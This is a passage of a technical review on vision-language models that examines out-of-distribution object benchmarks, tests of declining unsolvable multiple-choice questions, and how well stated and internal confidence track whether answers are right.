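These objects were selected because CLIP and BLIP-2 scored their names as a poor fit for the pictures. Other models that also learned from images and text would probably have difficulty with them too, so "OOD" here may mean no more than "difficult".

Lin and colleagues have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy. They repeated the selection on COCO's training photographs, which many open-source models were trained on. For 50 such models, they checked whether any training text about the same photograph mentioned the flagged object. They then estimated the share of flagged objects that were mentioned. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this share was at most 5% for 49 of the models and at most 2% for 27.

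This is decent evidence that training texts tend to leave out these objects. It doesn't show that the objects are new to the models, because a model whose training text never mentioned the fork in one photograph may still have been trained on descriptions of forks in thousands of others. Lin and colleagues also give no matching figure for ID objects, so we can't tell how unusual 5% is. Only two of the ten models they tested for accuracy, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, belong to the families in this check.

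They also compared OOD-H with a set of ordinary "hard samples", the COCO objects that an object detector, YOLOv8, detected with the lowest confidence. If OOD-H were merely difficult, they reasoned, the same models should struggle with both sets, but models that lost more on one tended to lose less on the other. InternVL2-8B lost 28 points on OOD-H and 8 on the hard samples, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 15 on OOD-H and 33 on the hard samples. Across nine models, the two losses had a correlation of −0.65. Only 206 of the 5,079 OOD-H objects, about 4%, were also among the hard samples.

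This shows that the two selection methods pick different difficult objects, but not that only one set is out-of-distribution. On average, the nine models lost about 19 points on each set. Lin and colleagues point out that losses on random subsets of the hard samples correlate with one another at above 0.9, far from −0.65. But those subsets all came from the same detector, so they would be expected to resemble one another. A third selection tool might well have produced a set unlike either. Some of the "hard" objects may also not be in the images at all, because the published procedure categorizes each object by the detector's guess, with no mention of checking that guess against COCO's labels.

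The way Lin and colleagues chose their design is a bigger problem. They tried one, two, three and four scoring models. The LVLMs under test did much worse with two than with one, and most of them recovered somewhat with three or four. Lin and colleagues chose two, arguing that this set came closest to what is really OOD for LVLMs, and they judged closeness by the lower accuracy. They chose the threshold of 0.05 in a similar way, because it gave a gap of 7.4 points between the two splits for Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the ten models in the results, compared with less than 2 points for lower thresholds.

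The worry about circularity is therefore mostly right, since the test defines OOD partly by what the tested models got wrong. Its results don't depend on CLIP and BLIP-2 in particular, because replacing one or both with similar models changed accuracy by only about 2 points. But the replacements also match images with texts, so they may have the same weaknesses. OOD-H is best understood as a collection of objects that captions tend to omit and that CLIP-type models match poorly.

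### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Asking models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. On OOD-H, it raised the accuracy of Gemini, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 by 9 to 10 points. On ID images, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o by 14 points, Llama-3.2 by 18 and LLaVA-NeXT by 20.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning about an OOD image starts from a false assumption and builds on it. This can't explain why the largest losses were on ID images, where GPT-4o lost 14 points, compared with only about 1.5 on OOD-H.

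Half of the questions have "yes" as the right answer and half have "no". The paper reports recall, which is the accuracy on the "yes" half. Subtracting recall from twice the overall accuracy gives the accuracy on the "no" half. The table shows the accuracy on each half, in percent, first without step-by-step reasoning and then with it.

| Model and images | Accuracy where "yes" is right | Accuracy where "no" is right |
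|---|---|---|
| Gemini, OOD-H | 66 → 65 | 61 → 82 |
| InternVL2-8B, OOD-H | 52 → 48 | 66 → 90 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, OOD-H | 57 → 57 | 60 → 77 |
| GPT-4o, ID | 96 → 93 | 88 → 63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, ID | 84 → 85 | 85 → 45 |

Nearly all of the gains and losses are on questions whose correct answer is "no". On OOD-H, those are the negated questions, such as whether an image does *not* contain a fork. Reasoning seems to have helped Gemini understand the negation rather than find the fork, since finding the fork more reliably should also have helped with the plain question.

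The losses may instead come from the scoring method. Lin and colleagues searched each reply for the word "yes" or "no". This works for a short answer, but a paragraph of reasoning can easily contain the wrong word before it reaches the right conclusion. Reading a sample of GPT-4o's replies would help check this. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with unusual images, and even weaker evidence for recent models that reason before answering without being asked.

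### When every offered answer is wrong

In all of these questions, the model could have given a right answer. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, took away that possibility. They started from MMBench, a general multiple-choice test about images, and studied three ways in which a question can become unsolvable:

- *Absent answer*: the question suits the image, but the correct option is missing. The picture shows a red bus, and the model has to choose its colour from blue, green and yellow.
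- *Incompatible answers*: the options have nothing to do with the question. The model has to choose the colour of the bus from Tuesday, a violin and Peru.
- *Incompatible question*: the question has nothing to do with the image. The picture shows a bus, and the question is what the dog is eating.

(The buses are invented.) In each case, the model should decline to choose.

Kim and colleagues' test resembles an absent-answer question with 200 options, except that their prompt included *none of these classes*. A yellowhammer shown with "goldfinch" on the list is much like a red bus shown with "orange" among the colours. The incompatible questions are more like far-OOD images, because none of the options comes close to fitting.

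Miyai and colleagues found that most models, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, struggled to varying degrees. LLaVA-1.5 did adequately on the ordinary MMBench questions but was notably bad at declining the unsolvable ones. An operator therefore can't infer from a good score on a standard test that a model will decline when it should.

A high rate of declining doesn't tell them enough either, because a model can achieve it by declining everything. The benchmark therefore pairs each unsolvable question with a solvable version. *Dr. No* (2026), which proposes a method for getting vision-language models to abstain, describes the measure as *dual accuracy*: the model earns a point only if it answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. If $s$ is the share of solvable questions it gets right and $u$ the share of unsolvable ones it declines, dual accuracy $d$ must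 satisfy

$$\max(0,\; s + u - 1) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(s, u)$$

A model that answers $s$ = 80% of solvable questions correctly and declines $u$ = 60% of unsolvable ones (invented figures) could have a dual accuracy anywhere from 40% to 60%. It scores 60% if it correctly answers the solvable version of every question it declines, and 40% if the questions it fails to decline are all ones whose solvable version it answers correctly. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 0%. LLaVA-v1.6 rejected nearly every image in Kim and colleagues' test, and a model that behaved that way here would score close to 0%.

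Other tests make questions unanswerable in different ways. *TUBench* (2024) focuses on images that lack the information the question asks for. This is probably the most common case in practice, as when someone photographs half a receipt and asks for the total. UNK-VQA, one of the benchmarks in *Dr. No*, alters ordinary pairs of images and questions by replacing a noun, changing an attribute or mismatching the scene. *Dr. No*'s version lets the model choose an explicit *Unanswerable* option.

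A model that can pick *Unanswerable* from a list only has to recognise the problem. Without that option, it must also decide to give a reply that isn't among the choices, so a low score could come from failure at either step. An operator whose prompt has no such option therefore shouldn't rely on results from tests that provide one.

Researchers were still working on remedies in 2025 and 2026. *CLIP-UP* (2025) adds a lightweight component that lets existing models detect unanswerable questions, both multiple-choice and open-ended. *Dr. No* tries feature steering, which roughly means pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. This continued work suggests that at least some models still had trouble abstaining, but a proposed remedy is poor evidence of how the strongest models behave.

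For those, the better evidence comes from *Detect Before You Leap*, described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did at least as well as a purpose-built detector. But that result covers only incompatible questions, such as those about a dog that isn't in the picture. Absent answers are probably harder because one of the wrong options is nearly right, as when a bus is almost orange. Lookalikes were harder for GPT-4o for the same reason. Progress on incompatible questions therefore may not carry over to absent answers.

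### Why would a model stay with the options on offer?

As described earlier, Kim and colleagues suggest two possible causes: training on matching image-text pairs, and later alignment training, which may teach a model to stay within the prompt.

They report that models often named objects that weren't on the list, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing so even when it could answer *none of these classes*. This doesn't fit a general reluctance to leave the list. The InternVL2 models seem instead to prefer a specific name that is nearly right to saying that no name fits. The results with Reflexive Guidance support this reading, because InternVL2-26B rejected far more OOD images once it could choose from names it had suggested itself.

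The alignment explanation doesn't fit this narrower preference well. *None of these classes* was one of the options, and the prompt explained when to use it, so a model that chose it was following instructions. Better instruction-following should have produced more rejections. The explanation fits better for unsolvable questions with no such option, because a model has to break the format to decline them.

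Training on matching pairs explains the preference more naturally. Captions describe what a picture shows and rarely what it doesn't, so a model sees "goldfinch" far more often in training than "none of these". But this can't be the full explanation, because language models do something similar without images. *TUBench* notes that they may confidently answer a question even when the text they have been given lacks the necessary information.

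The results of Lin and colleagues are also weak evidence against this explanation. A model that had learned only that texts match their images should tend to say yes when asked whether an object is present, but on OOD-H, LLaVA-NeXT said yes for only 41% of the objects that were there. The evidence is weak because a yes-or-no question makes "no" an easy answer, while a list of 200 names does not.

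The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to test one model at several stages of its training: after it has learned from image-text pairs, after instruction tuning and after training on human preferences. Researchers could give it the same unsolvable questions each time and compare the probability of "none of these" with that of the most probable wrong option. They would need probabilities rather than written answers because a model at the first stage may not follow instructions well enough to give a usable answer. If the wrong option is already more probable at the first stage, alignment can't be the original cause. If it overtakes "none of these" only later, the image-text pairs are probably not the cause.

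An easier experiment needs only the finished model. Researchers could replace the photograph of the yellowhammer with a sentence saying that the picture shows a yellowhammer, and leave the list and the rejection class unchanged. If the model still answers "goldfinch", the problem isn't how it connects images with text. If it now chooses *none of these classes*, that supports the matching-pairs explanation, although the sentence would also help a model that had failed to recognise the bird. The test should therefore use only birds that the model can name when asked without a list.

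Retraining would be less informative about the cause. Adding mismatched pairs to the image training or unanswerable questions to the instruction training might well increase rejections, but either change could work whatever caused the problem.

Any of these experiments should also vary the position of the rejection option in the prompt. InternVL2-26B favoured names near the start of the list, so if *none of these classes* comes after 200 others, its position alone could explain some of the missing rejections.

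## Does confidence stated in words track whether the answer is right?

When a question has a right answer, a model's stated confidence only weakly indicates whether the model has found it. The numbers are usually too high, especially on hard questions. Stronger models still tend to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. But most of the numbers are a few round values near the top of the scale, so an operator can't rely on a cut-off such as 90%.

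### Ways to ask

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) ended each question by asking the model to rate its confidence in its answer between 0 and 100%. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can ask the model for a number for every option, as Kim and colleagues did with 201 options, or for its best few guesses with a probability for each.

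A model can also express confidence in words, such as "fairly sure" or "might". These are easy to read, but their calibration is hard to measure because someone must first decide what percentage "fairly sure" stands for. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, dropped 54 replies that hedged with words like "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedging words with scores from 1 to 5 and with "I don't know", using short stories that either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open. Earlier studies treated "I don't know" as a separate issue, but the comparison makes sense because a user should respond to "I don't know" much as they would to "5% sure".

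For questions about quantities, the prompt can ask for an interval. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro showed two models a photograph of floating lanterns and asked for a 95% confidence interval for the number of lanterns. GPT-4V answered 12 to 22 and Gemini Pro Vision 15 to 19, but there were 23. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead asks for a lower and upper limit on the confidence itself.

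The last approach is to ask a second question about the first answer. The user might challenge the answer or ask for an explanation, then see whether the stated confidence drops. This requires at least one more request per image.

### From text to photographs

Researchers tried these methods on language models before they tried them on images. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested five models on eight datasets and found that most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of more than 37 points. The paper suggests that models imitate how people talk about confidence. Training on human feedback may make this worse, because it will reward assurance if users prefer assured answers, as Michael and colleagues note, citing Tian and colleagues (2023).

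Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's study was an early test of the same idea on vision-language models. They collected 39 private photographs from Japan, so that the exact images would not be in any training set, and wrote deliberately difficult questions about them. Some questions were about the number of objects or people, and others were about where the photograph was taken. They ran each question once, in December 2023. They also gave language models 100 text questions per task. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

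| Model and task | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, photographs | 51.2 | 62.6 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, photographs | 50.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4, maths problems | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5, maths problems | 25.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4, positive or negative sentences | 92.0 | 78.5 |

On the photographs, the ECE was 11.3 points for GPT-4V and 38.4 for Gemini Pro Vision. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also averaged the gaps with their signs, so that overconfidence and underconfidence could cancel out. Nothing canceled, so neither model was underconfident in any confidence bin. In one case of overconfidence, GPT-4V counted one octopus in a picture of five and stated 100% confidence.

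With 39 images, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 16 points. Chance could explain GPT-4V's overconfidence, but Gemini Pro Vision's is far too large for that. GPT-4V also declined to count a flock of birds and gave its confidence as 0%, which helped its result because it counts as a perfectly calibrated mistake, much like LLaVA-v1.6's rejections in Kim and colleagues' test. The interval questions covered only six images, too few to measure how often a 95% interval contains the right number.

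The maths results are more informative than the photograph results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both stated 99.8% confidence on average, but GPT-3.5 was right a quarter of the time and GPT-4 nearly always. GPT-4 had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) because it was better at maths, not because its stated confidence was different. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro raise the possibility that differences in ECE come from accuracy alone, which may also be true of many newer results.

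### Too high on average, and worst on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of text-only questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Accuracy rose strongly with confidence overall, but most models were too confident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and not confident enough on easier science questions.

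Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set in which they could change the difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the actual chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

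Confidence therefore moved in the right direction, but not far enough. No fixed correction would work, because subtracting 25 points would fix the confidence in the one-year guesses but greatly worsen the underconfidence in the 20-year guesses.

Models also vary widely around the average. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with each additional point of difficulty. This value would be roughly 1 if a model's stated confidence did not change with difficulty. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.604 for GPT-4o, but 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other six models.

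The difficulty of a LifeEval question is easy to see, because a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A model that misreads a blurred label in a photograph may have no similar sign that the question is hard, so the LifeEval results don't show that reasoning models have solved the problem.

Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test for recent models. It consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, some with images, and asks for a stated confidence with each answer. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for it, reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. In the notation used earlier for ECE, this is

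$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so for the same bins the RMS error is never below the ECE. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on the test, reproduces Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026. The table's last column is the sum of accuracy and RMS error, which is an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence. All figures are percentages.

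| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

These errors are very large. The strongest models have the lowest errors, but their higher accuracy alone could explain that, so it isn't clear evidence of progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 30 points below Nova Pro's, while its accuracy is about 41 points higher. If both models had stated about 85% confidence for every answer, Gemini's error would have been even lower.

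The exam exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because the hard-easy effect predicts the worst overconfidence on hard questions like these. Its answer key has errors too. A FutureHouse investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, which would make some justified confidence look like overconfidence. The published calibration errors also combine text and image questions, so they are only indirect evidence about images.

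A limited search found no calibration error figures for models released since February. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on a version of the exam called Diamond.

### Do right answers get higher numbers?

Overconfidence would do little harm if models reliably stated higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, because an operator could correct the scale. Dang and colleagues tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions about images, on five open-source models and two from OpenAI. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for separating right from wrong answers for six of the seven models. The number before the slash is for stated confidence, and the number after it is for *token confidence*, the probability the model computes for the letter of its chosen answer.

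| Model | MMBench | MMStar | ConBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.7 / 91.3 | 59.0 / 74.0 | 77.7 / 90.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.6 / 88.7 | 61.9 / 65.8 | 64.8 / 80.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.9 / 88.9 | 64.5 / 70.4 | 65.1 / 83.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 74.7 / 90.0 | 54.7 / 70.7 | 63.0 / 70.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 63.5 / 86.2 | 45.0 / 61.1 | 63.1 / 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.9 / 90.4 | 43.9 / 68.3 | 35.9 / 85.7 |

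For most of these models, stated confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is right, particularly on MMBench, where most of them do well. It is much less informative on MMStar, where the questions are harder. Qwen2.5-VL's results are below 50% on all three benchmarks, which means it tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Some of this may reflect poor formatting, because Dang and colleagues entered a default confidence of 50 when a reply omitted the number.

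Token confidence did better in every case in the table. That isn't a general rule, since on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, stated confidence ranked the answers better for at least four of the open-source models. (The next section looks at what else a model's internal signals contain.)

Dang and colleagues also report results for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MMBench, the stated confidence of these two models and GPT-4o followed accuracy closely, with an ECE of about 4 to 5 points in their plots, compared with 38 for Qwen2.5-VL. So the better proprietary models of 2025 could state reasonable confidence on ordinary questions about images. But MMBench is fairly easy for them, and a low ECE there doesn't guarantee a low ECE on other benchmarks. In the main results, GPT-4o's ECE was 6.0 points on MMBench and 21.7 on MMStar.

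### Six prompts, and why none of them was enough

If models only imitate the way people express confidence, a better prompt might get better numbers out of them. Dang and colleagues compared six:

- a plain request for a confidence from 0 to 100;
- reasoning step by step before giving it;
- splitting the task into parts and combining the confidence in each;
- self-probing, in which the model privately assesses each option before answering;
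- role-play as a cautious and humble expert who rarely claims 100%;
- a lower and upper limit instead of a single number.

Most of the stated confidence scores stayed between 95% and 100% whatever the prompt. Adding role-play and limits to the prompt spread the scores out more, but only for MiniCPM-V-2.6 and InternVL2.5-4B. The scores from Qwen2-VL-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision hardly changed.

Dang and colleagues publish detailed results for four of the prompts. Averaging these over four open-source models and the three benchmarks above gives the following figures, in percent:

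| Prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 18.6 | 57.7 |
| Step by step | 19.8 | 56.1 |
| Lower and upper limits | 21.5 | 62.9 |
| Self-probing | 22.2 | 55.3 |

Role-play had the lowest ECE, but giving limits separated right from wrong answers best, though its result of 62.9% is still poor. Dang and colleagues criticise the limits for a broad decline in performance and don't mention this advantage. The advantage may come from combining two numbers, which would produce fewer ties than one round number.

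Some prompts improved calibration by changing the answers. On MMBench, the Qwen model was right 69% of the time with self-probing, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20 points, and 80% of the time with role-play, with an ECE of 7. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 89% with self-probing and 87% with role-play. If the model was overconfident throughout, those were its actual averages, which means its confidence barely changed and the ECE fell because more answers were right.

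In the paper's example of a successful prompt, step-by-step reasoning lowered a model's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMBench from 16.77 to 6.99 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear. The model is named Qwen2-VL in the text and Qwen2.5-VL in the table, and the main results list an ECE of 37.64 for Qwen2.5-VL with the plain prompt. For MiniCPM-V-2.6, the step-by-step prompt made calibration worse.

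Dang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't fix calibration, because the effects of prompting varied with the model and the task, and wrong answers kept getting high confidence under every prompt. The evidence supports this for small open-source models. It is weaker for GPT-5 and Claude, because the detailed comparison doesn't include them.

### Adding token confidence

Dang and colleagues combine stated and token confidence into one score. They start with five measurements for each answer: the two confidences, how closely they agree, the top option's lead over the next one, and how concentrated the token probabilities are. A simple formula weights and adds these, then turns the sum into a probability that the answer is right. They fit the weights on questions with known answers and don't allow negative weights, so a higher confidence can never lower the score. Finally, they shift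 all the scores so that their average matches the model's accuracy.

This improved calibration. On MMStar, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 7.7 points, compared with 21.7 for stated confidence and 28.4 for token confidence. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B's ECE fell to 2.4 points, compared with 41.9 for the better of those two measures.

The combined score hardly improved the ranking. For the open-source models, its AUROC was lower than that of the better single measure about as often as it was higher. InternVL3.5-8B's combined score on MMMU-Pro was well calibrated, but its AUROC was 60.5%, compared with 70.4% for stated confidence alone. An operator who only wanted to decide which answers to check first would have done better with the stated confidence.

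Fitting any correction to questions with known answers would also produce some of the gain in calibration. Dang and colleagues compare their score with the raw confidences, which were not fitted this way. A fairer comparison would correct stated and token confidence separately on the same questions, to show whether combining them improves calibration further.

### Medical images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested four small models on 1,179 closed questions about medical images. With a plain request for confidence, the results, in percent and averaged over three datasets, were poor:

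| Model | ECE | AUROC | ECE after follow-up | AUROC after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 44.3 | 49.5 | 26.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.7 | 56.4 | 18.1 | 57.0 |
| Molmo | 27.7 | 51.9 | 19.8 | 55.3 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 25.6 | 49.6 | 14.5 | 59.3 |

LLaVA-Med is a medical model, and Du and colleagues suggest that training on medical data may harm calibration. MedVLM-R1 is also a medical model, but it had the lowest ECE of the four. Its designers trained it with reinforcement learning, so the training method may matter more than whether the data is medical.

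Warning the models that they would be punished for confident mistakes made little difference. It lowered LLaVA-Med's average ECE by less than two points and raised that of the other models. The follow-up in the table keeps the warning and adds a second prompt that challenges the model to defend its first answer. A separate language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then reads the exchange and states a new confidence.

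The follow-up cut the ECE considerably, but the final number comes from a second model, not the vision model, and the second model read an argument about the scan without seeing the scan. The AUROC stayed below 60% for all four models, which suggests that the second model mostly gave lower confidence scores to all answers, whether right or wrong. A doctor still couldn't use the number to decide which answers to check. These are also small models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do on the same questions.

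### A hospital that accepts only answers above 90%

Suppose that a hospital wants to use a model's answers without review if the stated confidence is above 90%, and to send the rest to a doctor. It tries this on 1,000 questions with known answers. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of the models above:

| Stated confidence (%) | Answers | Right | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
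| 100 | 300 | 264 | 88 |
| 95 | 400 | 336 | 84 |
| 90 | 200 | 144 | 72 |
| 80 | 100 | 56 | 56 |

The average confidence is 94% and the accuracy is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 14 points. Its confidence is still informative, since accuracy rises with each step in stated confidence. The AUROC is 65%, within the range that Dang and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

The hospital accepts the 700 answers with a stated confidence of 95 or 100. If those confidences were accurate, about 20 of the answers would be wrong, but 100 are. The rule still helps a little, since the error rate is 14% among accepted answers and 20% among all answers.

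Correcting the overconfidence doesn't make the rule useful. If the hospital replaced each stated value with the accuracy in the table, so that 100 became 88, 95 became 84, and so on, the ECE on these questions would be zero. But no answer would have a confidence above 90%, so the doctor would have to review all 1,000.

A stricter cut-off doesn't work either. If the hospital accepts only answers at 100%, 36 of those 300 answers (12%) are still wrong, and the number sent to the doctor rises from 300 to 700. There is no setting in between, because the model never states 97 or 98. Michael and colleagues found this rounding in most of the models they tested. On LifeEval, multiples of 5 made up 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models and 61% of those stated by reasoning models. Finer numbers would help only if they also separated right answers from wrong ones.

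A model's most confident answers can be its least accurate. Dang and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's answers on MMMU-Pro by stated confidence and accepted the most confident first. The error rate was about 81% among the most confident answers, about 62% when they accepted a moderate share, and about 67% when they accepted all of them. Their accuracy table implies an overall error rate of 47%, so the exact figures are doubtful. On ScienceQA, whose questions are easier, the error rate stayed below 10% whatever share they accepted. A hospital that had tested a rule for accepting confident answers only on questions like those would not have seen how often it fails on harder ones.

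The hospital therefore needs a fairly large trial on its own images. Even if the trial includes 300 answers with a stated confidence of 100%, and 88% of them are right, the true accuracy of such answers could plausibly be from about 84% to 92%. The hospital would also have to repeat the trial whenever the mix of easy and difficult scans changes, because answers with a stated confidence of 95% can have a different accuracy on easy scans than on difficult ones.

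## Do models hold better information about their errors than they state?

The hospital in the last example had only the model's stated confidence. Someone who runs an open-source model can also record its internal confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in several tests. But the evidence for this advantage is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and the advantage disappeared in the one test where degraded images made the models fail badly.

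### How to read internal confidence

The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. A one-letter answer gives a single probability, but a longer answer gives several, and the result depends on how they are combined. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 50%, 99% and 99%, their average is 83%, but their product, which is the probability of the whole answer, is 49%. When the prompt lists the possible answers, the first token often determines the rest, so an average can hide uncertainty about the answer.

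The other method is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's hidden states. They collect hidden states $h$ from many questions with known answers, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Some probes are more complicated, but the LVLM itself stays unchanged.

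A probe can easily learn shortcuts in a benchmark. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained one to tell answerable from unanswerable questions in the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues. It was right about 90% of the time without the images, so the wording alone must have been enough to classify most of the questions. In one part of *TUBench*, a probe given only the image was right over 99% of the time, because the benchmark's designers had made table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells. A high score on data like these doesn't show that the model detected a mismatch between image and question.

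### One hundred photographs of food

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers. The two open-source models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, have about 2 billion parameters each. They had to name the dish in each of 100 photographs, choosing from the right name and three random others. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate the faults of phone cameras:

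| Degradation | Setting | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Motion blur | blur radius | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Low light, with added noise | remaining brightness | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Glare | brightness multiplied by | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Rotation | tilt | 5° | 12° | 20° |
| Resampling | size before enlarging again | 50% | 30% | 15% |

Including the clean photographs, there were 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. The stated confidence was a number from 0 to 100, and the internal confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for how well each measure separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones in 11 of the conditions. The error counts are calculated from the published accuracies.

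| Images | Wrong answers out of 100 | Stated | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 49 | 92 |
| Low light, mild | 1 | 39 | 96 |
| JPEG, mild | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| JPEG, severe | 5 | 88 | 96 |
| Resampling, medium | 5 | 60 | 97 |
| Glare, medium | 7 | 64 | 85 |
| Motion blur, severe | 7 | 57 | 96 |
| Low light, medium | 8 | 61 | 92 |
| Resampling, severe | 8 | 50 | 95 |
| Glare, severe | 13 | 69 | 91 |
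| Low light, severe | 78 | 68 | 62 |

On the clean images, internal confidence scored 92% and stated confidence scored 49%, no better than chance, but both scores depend on how a single wrong answer ranked against 99 right ones. That answer had lower internal confidence than about 91 of the right ones, and its stated confidence tied with nearly all of theirs. Mild JPEG compression also produced one wrong answer, and stated confidence scored 100% on those images.

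Ferdous calls the difference on clean images statistically robust because the 95% intervals, 47–51% and 86–97%, don't overlap. But he computed them by repeatedly resampling the same 100 answers, only one of which was wrong, so they don't reflect how a second wrong answer would have scored. Qwen2-VL made exactly one mistake in each of the four conditions he lists as robust.

The seven conditions with 5 to 13 mistakes are better evidence. Internal confidence did better in all of them, with an average AUROC of 93%, compared with 64% for stated confidence. Each condition used the same photographs, so some of the mistakes are probably the same too, but the pattern is consistent enough to believe that internal confidence was the better signal under moderate degradation.

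The prompt may have made stated confidence look worse than another prompt would have. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. The prompt contained a single sample reply, "pizza" with a confidence of 85, and Kim and colleagues had found that models tend to copy a lone example. Ferdous chose this prompt after trying three on five images, because the other two produced no usable replies. He acknowledges that the prompt may partly explain the near-constant numbers.

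SmolVLM stated a readable confidence number in only one of fifteen attempts. Its internal confidence also separated its mistakes from its correct answers less well than Qwen2-VL's did, with an AUROC of 75% under severe JPEG compression (11 mistakes) and 67% under severe glare (26 mistakes).

### Why the reliability diagrams looked alike

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each confidence bin against the bin's average confidence, so a well-calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. On the clean images, the diagrams for Qwen2-VL's two signals looked much the same, with points close to the diagonal, because the model was right 99% of the time and both signals were nearly always above 80%.

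The diagrams can't show how answers rank within a bin. Nearly all of the stated numbers fell into one bin, and moving the wrong answer from the top of that bin to the bottom would leave the bin's accuracy unchanged and its average confidence almost unchanged. The invented example where a model stated 60% every time and had a perfect ECE has the same problem. Ferdous recommends AUROC instead, which is right in principle, but AUROC isn't very informative when there is only one mistake.

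### When the pictures went dark

In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and its internal confidence by 5.7. Internal confidence was slightly better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 60.6 points, compared with 65.0 for stated confidence. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its internal confidence fell only from 93.5% to 83.8%.

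Internal confidence also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 62% for Qwen2-VL and 54% for SmolVLM, neither clearly different from chance. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence scored 68%, so asking the model worked at least as well in this condition. Qwen2-VL made more mistakes here than in the other 18 conditions combined (78 compared with about 65), so this result deserves at least as much attention as the one on clean images.

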